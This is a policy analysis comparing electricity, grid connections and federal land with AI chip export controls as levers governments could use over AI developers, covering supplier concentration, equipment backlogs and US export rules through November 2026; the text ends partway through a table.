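# Electricity and site access compared with chip export controls as leverage over AI developers

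## What are the two levers, and what makes an input usable as leverage?

Developers need large amounts of computing capacity, or compute, to train and run advanced AI systems. Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors that do many calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Tens of thousands of these chips may work together in a single data center, which needs land and a large, steady supply of electricity. A government that wants a say in who builds advanced AI, and on what terms, can therefore control the chips or the electricity and land needed to run them.

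The United States already uses the chip lever. Its export control laws require a government licence before certain goods or technology, including advanced AI chips, can go to certain places, buyers or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. The energy lever is mostly a proposal. Some writers suggest that developers should get a grid connection, a power supply or a lease on a federal site, such as Department of Energy or military land, only after accepting safety obligations. Governments and utilities already attach conditions to such access, but they do so for grid reliability, cost and planning rather than AI safety.

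Leverage here is the ability to make a developer accept an obligation by controlling something it needs. Its strength depends on the developer's outside option, meaning its best alternative if refused. A company that can buy similar chips elsewhere or build the same site in the next state loses little from a refusal, so it has little reason to accept terms. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that users cannot easily avoid and that someone can close or attach conditions to.

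### What an AI data center contains

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes its parts. Workers mount the chips in cabinets called racks. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors, and networking chips that let them work as one machine. A rack of the previous generation already drew more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs it, and large chillers or cooling towers release it outside.

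The electricity comes from the grid, from power plants at the data center (called on-site or behind-the-meter generation), or from both. The on-site plants usually burn natural gas, and diesel generators provide backup power in emergencies. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines and add a grid connection as the site grew.

Different companies supply each part. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the chips from design to data center: Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines it uses to print circuit patterns on silicon. For electricity, the developer deals with a local utility or grid operator. A site of this size counts as a large load,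 a customer big enough to need special study before connection, though the threshold in megawatts varies by jurisdiction. The process and agreement for physically connecting the site to the grid are called interconnection. The agreement may also provide for curtailment, a temporary cut in the customer's electricity use. The land may belong to a private owner or a federal agency.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including buildings, electrical equipment and land. A missing power connection can therefore idle hardware worth about twice as much as the rest of the site. That strengthens the case for using energy as leverage, but it also gives developers good reason to spend heavily on power from outside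 the grid.

### Four tests for leverage

The usual case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They observe that the most capable models need the most compute, and argue that four properties of compute make it practical to govern.

Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big building with conspicuous cooling and power equipment. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if only by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, and several steps are each dominated by a single company. The paper rates compute high on all four properties and rates no other input (data, algorithms or human talent)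 high on any. It does not rate electricity, which it treats mainly as a sign that a large cluster of chips is present.

Comparing chips with electricity requires tests that fit any input. Detectability and quantifiability merge into one test, whether a government can observe use. Excludability becomes whether it can withhold access, and concentration becomes how many suppliers there are. The absence of substitutes is only implicit in the original four properties, through Sastry and colleagues' argument that frontier models cannot do without compute and that chip supply is slow to expand. Electricity needs a separate test for substitutes because a developer can replace one source of it with another. Edward Fishman, a scholar of economic sanctions, makes this requirement explicit in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), where he argues that a true chokepoint needs a dominant market share,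 no short-term substitutes, and the ability to hurt the target much more than oneself.

The number of suppliers matters because a buyer refused by one of many sellers can order from another. Fishman applies the same logic to access to buyers, using US tariffs as an example of leverage that failed. President Trump expected other countries to yield in 2025 because the United States is the world's largest importer. But it takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country that lost the whole American market could still sell to nearly 90 percent of the world market. Brazil and China both exported much less to the United States that year, yet both set records for total exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ties the force of chip export controls to the small number of advanced manufacturers. That concentration can fade, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)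 warns that other countries could build their own chip industries and so remove that leverage.

Even when an input has only one supplier, it gives a government no leverage unless the government can stop the supply. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, which Sastry and colleagues cite as a failed attempt to control an algorithm. A method is information, so once it is published anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Chips are different because two users cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time.

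Observation is necessary because a developer can accept an obligation and then ignore it. Compliance with rules on the use of finished AI models is hard to monitor because running one copy of a model takes relatively little compute. If the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) leak or become public, regulators will struggle to find the computers that run it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments also need some oversight of development, which takes place on large clusters.

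Fishman uses medical masks as a cautionary example of leverage lost to substitutes. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing held back exports, American stores ran out. By the summer masks were plentiful again, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China's market share and ability to withhold masks gave it leverage for only a few months.

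Fishman's condition about asymmetric harm concerns the harm to the government using a lever rather than its power over the developer, so it is not one of the four tests. It still affects whether a government will use a lever that passes them. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly find other buyers, yet the US government exempted most Canadian goods from its 25 percent tariff, which by one economist's estimate would have cost about $700 per American household.

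Both levers are also limited to AI that needs a lot of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model trained with so little compute would also cover many harmless ones.

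### Cutting users off and watching them

A government that controls a supply point can use it to restrict others or to gather information about them, and may be able to do one without the other. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) described both uses in *Weaponised interdependence*, for international networks of money and information. These networks tend to develop a few heavily used hubs, because each new user gains by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can limit or penalise its use by others, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer could see everyone.

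Besides position, both require the state to have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the relevant orders. The article's two cases differ in what those institutions could order. In financial messaging, which runs largely through the SWIFT network, the United States and its allies together could both demand information and cut other countries off. On the internet, the United States could oblige the central companies to hand over information without any ally's consent, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they exclude another state.

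The distinction also applies to AI's inputs, with some adjustment. A local utility is not a hub in a global network, and a developer can often choose another utility's territory. But a developer requesting interconnection has to specify how much power the site needs and where, so a regulator might learn a good deal from the request even without the authority to refuse it for safety reasons. With chips, by contrast, a government may be able to block a sale but lose track of exported chips once they change hands.

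Using a hub against others also gives them a reason to build around it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure for international trade, and Germany responded by working on wireless. By the time the two political scientists returned to the subject in *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, the United States had to consider other powers' chokepoints as well as its own. China, for instance, refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Fishman.

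### From chips to megawatts

A simple formula connects the levers:

site power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

The overhead multiplier accounts for the power used by everything at the site other than the AI chips. Epoch AI estimated it for Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation before Rubin. Other parts of the server multiply the GPUs' power by 1.53, networking and management equipment outside the servers by a further 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses at peak operation by a further 1.4, for a combined multiplier of 2.44.

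The power of a Rubin GPU is less settled. NVIDIA assumes 1.8 kilowatts for one version in a June 2026 datasheet, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a final rating of 2.3 kilowatts. At the higher figure, each chip needs 2.3 × 2.44, or about 5.6, kilowatts of site power, so a 100-megawatt site can support roughly 17,800 chips.

NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site in a configuration it calls MaxLPS, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including all other equipment. At their full 2.3 kilowatts each, the GPUs alone would use 92 megawatts and leave 8 for everything else, so NVIDIA's figure seems to assume that the chips run below their maximum rating. Overhead may also be lower than it was for GB200, because the new racks can be cooled with warmer water. Epoch AI cites an average cooling and facility factor of 1.14 for specialised AI data centers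 in 2023, but that is a yearly average, and a power connection has to cover the peak.

| Assumptions for a 100-megawatt site | Site power per chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 kW chip, overhead 2.44 | 5.6 kW | about 17,800 |
| 1.8 kW chip, overhead 2.44 | 4.4 kW | about 22,800 |
| 1.8 kW chip, overhead 1.99 (cooling factor of 1.14) | 3.6 kW | about 27,900 |
| NVIDIA's MaxLPS configuration | 2.5 kW | 40,000 |

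These figures are rough, and the highest is more than double the lowest. A regulator who knows only a site's megawatts can judge the scale of the cluster but not the number of chips to within a factor of two. The site in the example would be fairly small. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks average about 157 megawatts of computing equipment each before cooling, or 15.1 gigawatts combined.

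Either lever can set the limit on what a developer runs. A company with 40,000 chips and power for half of them can run only 20,000 at once. But a fixed power cap would allow more compute with each generation of chips. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as much model output per megawatt from Rubin as from GB200 on one test model, and the cap would still allow more compute if real gains were much smaller.

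### Two views of energy as a lever

One view is that energy is a strong lever that governments have neglected. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) adds energy to the usual list of AI's inputs and calls its supply "a key lever for policymakers", since governments can approve, restrict or modify energy projects. Electricity is also scarce where developers want it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats it as the most binding constraint on the growth of American computing capacity. Supporters add that people can copy software and smuggle chips, whereas a site that draws hundreds of megawatts stays where it is and usually needs permits and a utility's cooperation. An energy lever would also have different weaknesses from chip controls, so one might work where the other fails.

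The opposing view is that energy is too dispersed to be useful as leverage. Almost every country generates electricity, from many fuels, and a developer who dislikes the terms of a grid connection can install gas turbines or go abroad. Data centers account for only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity supply, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and the rest of the economy depends on the same grids, so broad restrictions would mostly affect other people. Scarcity doesn't make energy a chokepoint either, since masks were scarce in the spring of 2020 without being one.

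Part of the disagreement comes from treating electricity in general and a large supply at a particular site as the same good. Electricity is produced in many places, and no government could ration the world's supply to AI developers. A reliable supply of several hundred megawatts at one location within a year or two is much harder to find, and in any given place very few organisations may be able to provide it.

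## How few suppliers stand behind the chips, and how many behind the power?

Making an AI chip takes several companies. One designs the processor, another manufactures it, a third supplies the memory, and someone joins the two in one package. The factories also need machines that print the circuit patterns. If every supplier at any one of these stages refuses, the chip can't be made. Electricity comes from thousands of power plants that feed shared grids, and if one owner refuses to sell, another can usually replace it.

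### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, is still the largest AI chip designer. Voronoi's *Ranked: The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts its shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the computing power from the five designers in the ranking. H100 equivalents measure a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic relative to Nvidia's older H100 GPU. Google shipped 976,000 (about 22 percent), AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and China's Huawei 132,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026. The two figures may not count the same thing, so they are only weak evidence that Nvidia's share fell over the year.

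Nvidia's strongest competition comes from its own customers. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centers, account for about three-quarters of the non-Nvidia computing power in the ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, TPUs. Amazon was running roughly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for the AI developer Anthropic at its Indiana campus by October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*. Some smaller cloud companies are also moving to rival chips. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that these chips were gaining customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

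All these shares are estimates. Chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, as Epoch AI points out, and two chips with the same peak speed can differ in usefulness because of their memory or software. Concentration is probably least secure in chip design, because the largest buyers can afford to develop their own chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

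Nvidia's loss of market share matters less to a government than to Nvidia's shareholders, because Google, Amazon and AMD are also American and rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent. Seven smaller companies bring the top ten's share to 96.5 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

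TrendForce's figures cover all contract chip manufacturing, including chips for televisions and phones, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) forecasts a much lower share for TSMC this year, 44 percent, because it uses a wider definition of the market that also includes companies manufacturing their own designs.

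TSMC has competitors at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both released devices made with 2-nanometer processes, the newest generation, in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those devices were laptop and phone processors, so they show that both companies can make very advanced chips, but not that they can make large AI processors in TSMC's volumes.

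Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American company Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent.

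TSMC also packages the chips, using its CoWoS process to join processor and memory on a shared base. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield (the share of units that work). Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

A simple index, the inverse of what economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, puts these markets on one scale:

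effective number of suppliers = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared market shares)

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared market shares gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated. For high-bandwidth memory (HBM), this is 1 ÷ (0.50² + 0.33² + 0.18²), or about 2.6. The figure is 2.1 for chip design, 1.9 for contract manufacturing and exactly 1 for EUV lithography.

A government needs only one stage this narrow, provided nobody can avoid it. The ranking of the existing suppliers does not matter much. HBM went from 2.1 effective suppliers to 2.6 in a year, but a rule binding the same three companies would have covered the whole market both times. New entrants would weaken the government's leverage more. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of the general memory market (DRAM) from 4 to 10 percent over the same year, although Counterpoint does not list it among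 HBM makers.

How long the concentration lasts also matters, because some ways of using it take years to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that controls built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. That is about as long as the concentration is likely to last, according to the paper.

The stages of the chip supply chain with the fewest suppliers are also spread over several countries, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so to enforce export controls the United States needs either those governments' cooperation or legal authority over their companies.

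### Electricity in the country and at the site

The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities. Fewer than 200 are investor-owned companies, which serve roughly 70 percent of customers. About 2,000 belong to cities or other public bodies, and most of the rest are cooperatives owned by their customers. The country also has more than 12,000 power plants of at least one megawatt, whose owners include utilities, independent producers and federal bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. No owner produces as much as a tenth of the country's electricity.

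These plants run on several fuels. Natural gas provides about 40 percent of US generation, renewables about a quarter, and nuclear power and coal a little under a fifth each. Seven regional grid operators, including PJM in the mid-Atlantic and ERCOT in Texas, run the transmission networks and wholesale markets that serve about two-thirds of demand. Elsewhere, utilities mostly run their own transmission.

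A developer that needs power at a particular site usually has much less choice. In most states the law gives one utility the exclusive right to serve each territory. Texas and about a dozen other states let large customers choose which company sells them electricity, but one company still owns the local wires, and a site cannot connect to the grid without it. Georgia is an unusual exception because it has let new customers that need at least 900 kilowatts choose their supplier since 1973, though each customer can choose only once.

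So the number of suppliers depends on when one counts them. A developer that has not yet bought land can approach dozens of utilities in several states, and it often does. Many of them will want the project for the revenue, and state officials will want the tax receipts. Once the developer has settled on a site and started to build, it faces one utility. The buildings, cooling plant and electrical equipment are hard to move. The chips can go elsewhere, but only if another site has power for them. (The developer may also generate its own electricity, which gives it a way round the local utility.)

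The local monopoly is therefore strongest after construction starts and before the power comes on. A developer would find it hard to escape a condition announced at that stage, but the next developer would learn to avoid the territory. A condition published in advance is fairer and easier to defend, but developers can avoid it by building elsewhere. A single utility or small state that demanded costly safety measures on its own would probably lose projects to its neighbours.

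If the same condition applied nationwide, a developer who wanted to stay in the United States could not avoid it by switching utilities, even with three thousand to choose from. Legislation could therefore make electricity a domestic chokepoint even though the industry has many suppliers. Chip supply is already concentrated, for foreign buyers as well as American ones.

### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

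The energy supply chain looks more like the chip supply chain when it comes to equipment for power plants and grid connections. The clearest case is the gas turbine, which burns gas to spin a generator. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 26 manufacturers with 44 assembly plants, but GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan together hold about 66 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity. BloombergNEF expects these three companies' share to reach roughly 70 percent by 2030, because they are adding most of the new capacity.

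All three have long queues. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts of gas turbine orders and reserved production slots for the third quarter of 2026, and it expects at least 130 by the end of the year. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, gives the company's annual capacity as 20 gigawatts, so the queue is about six years of work at the present rate. GE Vernova plans to reach 30 gigawatts a year in 2030. By August it had already filled more than half of its production for 2031.

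Jaffe puts the backlog at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy, with a wait of about three years, and at 32 to 35 gigawatts for Mitsubishi. With GE Vernova's, the three queues total roughly 225 gigawatts. BloombergNEF's figures imply that the three companies can now build about 44 gigawatts a year, so filling the combined queue would take about five years. This estimate is rough because GE Vernova's total includes reservations, while the Siemens total seems to include only firm orders. Customers are willing to pay extra for earlier delivery, and Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said speed was "currently more critical than efficiency", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

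Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are also slow to arrive. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* puts the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 weeks for a generator step-up unit, which connects a power plant to the transmission network. Power Magazine reported that demand for step-up units had grown 274 percent since 2019 and that the price of power transformers had risen 77 percent. The wait may have shortened since. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest, with much new factory capacity due in 2026.

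Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that route power and isolate faults, had an average lead time of 44 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

No small group of companies dominates transformers or switchgear the way three companies dominate turbines. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, Hyundai, Hyosung and several Chinese companies all make large transformers, while Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens and Eaton are among the main switchgear makers. Many of the factories are outside the United States. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would meet about 80 percent of American demand for power transformers in 2025, according to Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?*. In a sign of consolidation, GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current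 into a transformer.

### Would the equipment make a better chokepoint?

Turbines are a plausible source of leverage. The three main makers are in the United States and two allied countries, and a developer that lost its place in the queue today might wait until the 2030s for another. A government could use this leverage without banning sales, by giving priority to buyers that accept safety obligations.

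But turbine production is much less concentrated than AI chip production. If the big three were equal in size and the other 23 makers were equal to one another, the market would have 6.7 effective suppliers, and inequality within either group would lower that number only somewhat. The smaller makers matter because a data center needs little of the total. BloombergNEF expects expansions of 35 gigawatts to bring annual capacity to 102 gigawatts by 2030, which implies about 67 today. A one-gigawatt site would need about 1.5 percent of a year's output, plus spares. Companies outside the big three can build about 23 gigawatts a year. They have other customers and some of their machines are small, but a developer refused by TSMC has no comparable alternative.

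Turbines are also general-purpose goods. Siemens Energy expects a world market of 110 to 120 gigawatts a year, according to S&P Global, of which 70 to 80 gigawatts is a base market driven largely by countries replacing coal with gas. A restriction on turbine sales would have to separate data centers from these other buyers. It could do that for a power plant next to a data center, but a plant that feeds the grid supplies all the grid's customers, which may include the data center.

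The shortage may not last either. BloombergNEF warns that weaker demand from AI, slow construction or cheaper batteries could leave the industry with too many factories, as earlier booms did. Siemens Energy's demand forecast exceeds the capacity that BloombergNEF expects for 2030, but a company that sells turbines has reason to be optimistic. The wait for turbines shortens as factories expand, whereas ASML would still be the only maker of EUV machines even if it had no backlog.

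The narrowest point may be further up the turbine supply chain. BloombergNEF says the supply of parts now limits deliveries, including turbine blades cast as a single crystal of metal, large forgings and special alloys. Aircraft engine makers compete for some of the same parts. Control over blades would therefore affect much more than power stations and be a very indirect way to influence an AI developer.

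Transformers and switchgear are in one way a better point of control than turbines, because a large data center can hardly do without them, whether its power comes from the grid or from its own plant. But many manufacturers in many countries make them, and utilities are themselves short of transformers. Power Magazine cites a modelled shortfall of 30 percent for power transformers in 2025. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt's Law”* counts such shortages among the constraints that markets can address over time.

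The energy chain, then, has concentrated equipment that a developer can avoid and unavoidable equipment that is not very concentrated. Chipmaking has stages that are both. At present a government with influence over turbine makers could delay some projects by years, and delay is worth something if the aim is to gain time. It would do less to make a developer accept a permanent obligation. Turbines run for decades, so a developer that has taken delivery need not come back soon, whereas one that wants to stay at the frontier has to buy new chips every few years. (Whether governments could also restrict exports of energy equipment is a separate matter.)

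### One federal landlord, many private sites

Only the federal government can lease out federal land, so in a narrow sense it has a monopoly. A developer may deal with the Department of Energy, the Army or the Air Force, but they are all part of the same government. In 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

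The monopoly covers only particular plots, and private landowners offer many others. A developer will accept safety terms in a lease only if they cost less than the site's advantage over the best private alternative. That advantage is mostly time, if the federal site already has transmission lines or can get permits sooner. If a developer already has the chips, and computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt (Epoch AI's figure) and lasts, say, five years, getting power a year early is worth around $6 billion per gigawatt. Safety testing and outside audits would probably cost far less than that. A cap on the size of training runs might cost the developer more, in which case it would choose private land.

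The table lists the number of suppliers and their shares at each stage. Turbine shares are measured by capacity, chip design shares by computing power, and the other market shares by revenue.

| Stage | Suppliers | Leading shares | Home countries | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design (Q4 2025) | 5 main designers | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | US, China | 2.1 |
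| Contract chipmaking, all chips (Q2 2026) | 10 with 96.5% of sales | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 1.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory (Q2 2026) | 3 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, US | 2.6 |
| Advanced packaging | 1 at large scale | TSMC dominant | Taiwan | close to 1 |
| EUV lithography machines | 1 | ASML 100% | Netherlands | 1 |
| Electricity, whole US | about 3,000 utilities, over 12,000 plants | no generation owner with 10% | US | very high |
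| Grid connection at a chosen site | usually 1 | local utility 100% | US | 1 |
| Gas turbines | 26 | top three 66% | US, Germany, Japan | at most 6.7 |
| Large transformers and switchgear | many | no dominant group | US, Europe, Japan, South Korea, China | not known |
| Data center land | 1 federal landlord, many private owners | no dominant owner | US | high |

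## Can a government withhold AI chips?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The government can stop a manufacturer from shipping to a customer it knows about, but it has had more trouble keeping chips out of China after someone else has bought them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not buy. American officials have also changed their minds several times about which chips to withhold.

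### How a chip control works

An exporter goes through the same steps for every sale. Nvidia's H200, a data-center GPU two generations older than Rubin, makes a good example.

The exporter begins by classifying the chip. US export rules contain a list of controlled goods, each with a code, and advanced AI chips come under 3A090. (Computers that contain them come under 4A090.) The classification depends mainly on total processing performance, or TPP:

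TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip does half as many operations per second. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high, but its figures include a shortcut for skipping zeros in the data, which the rules exclude. Any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs in the strictest category, 3A090.a, and the H200 has more than three times that. A slower chip can also belong there if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon. Without this rule, a company could avoid the control by selling several small chips in place of a large one.

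The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer and the use, any of which can make a licence necessary. Exporters need a licence to ship 3A090.a chips to China and several dozen other countries, or to companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk. They also need one, wherever the buyer is located, if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Military and weapons uses bring further restrictions. Many of these tests depend on what the exporter knows, which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot ignore warning signs.

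Export licence applications go to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends largely on the review policy for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses almost every application. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each one and can attach conditions. A refusal keeps chips from a developer, but BIS needs a licence with conditions to make the developer accept an obligation in exchange for them.

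Shipping without a required license can bring a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports, which a data-center operator may fear more than a fine.

US export law covers the H200 even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad with American technology.

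### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original test covered both the speed of the chips and the speed of the links between them, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The revision dropped the link test, and Nvidia responded with a slower chip, the H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, but by July it agreed to let sales resume.

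The revision also introduced the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Before then, a Chinese company could order through a subsidiary in a country where the chips needed no licence.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide, with easier terms for some countries, and added a control on the weights of certain closed AI models. A middle group of countries would have faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalent chips, not counting small orders of up to about 1,700, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would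 not enforce the rule.

After the announcement, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test for the fastest chips had lapsed with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the test to a different section of the regulations. A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied, because it was older than the rule. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company had therefore needed a licence all along. The guidance allowed legitimate data-center operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice, presumably because some had bought them while the requirements were unclear.

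### January 2026: chips for China, with conditions

By the time of that guidance, BIS had already opened a way to sell some chips to China itself. On 15 January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the TPP limit at 36,000.

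The law firm Morgan Lewis lists the conditions in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and Chinese orders must not delay American ones or use factory capacity that American customers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. The Chinese customer must screen its own users, and the exporter must name any remote users it expects in countries of concern. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).

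Because of the testing requirement, chips from Taiwan must enter the United States before going to China. They incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, which the White House announced the day before the rule took effect. President Trump had earlier said that the United States would allow H200 sales in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

The opening also covered only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would still presume denial for the same chips at the company's subsidiary in Singapore.

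For AI safety, the licence conditions are more interesting than the chips. They require a foreign customer to control who uses its hardware after the sale, and the seller to disclose who those users will be. Neither requirement covers how safely anyone develops a model, but BIS could probably add a safety condition to a licence in the same way if it judged the risk a matter of national security. Checking that the customer complied would be harder than writing the condition.

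### November 2026: chips for rent

A company that cannot buy a chip can rent time on one from a cloud provider. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity this way was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese developers could therefore use chips in Malaysia or Singapore that nobody could lawfully ship to them. By early November 2026 Nvidia itself had started to limit the practice, reportedly by telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

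The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision, section 744.24, controls the chips rather than redefining rental as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are for a data center that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company may therefore need a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

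The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPPs of all the chips serving such customers. The table converts it into a number of chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Below January's ceiling of 21,000? | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | yes | 574 |
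| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | no | 334 |

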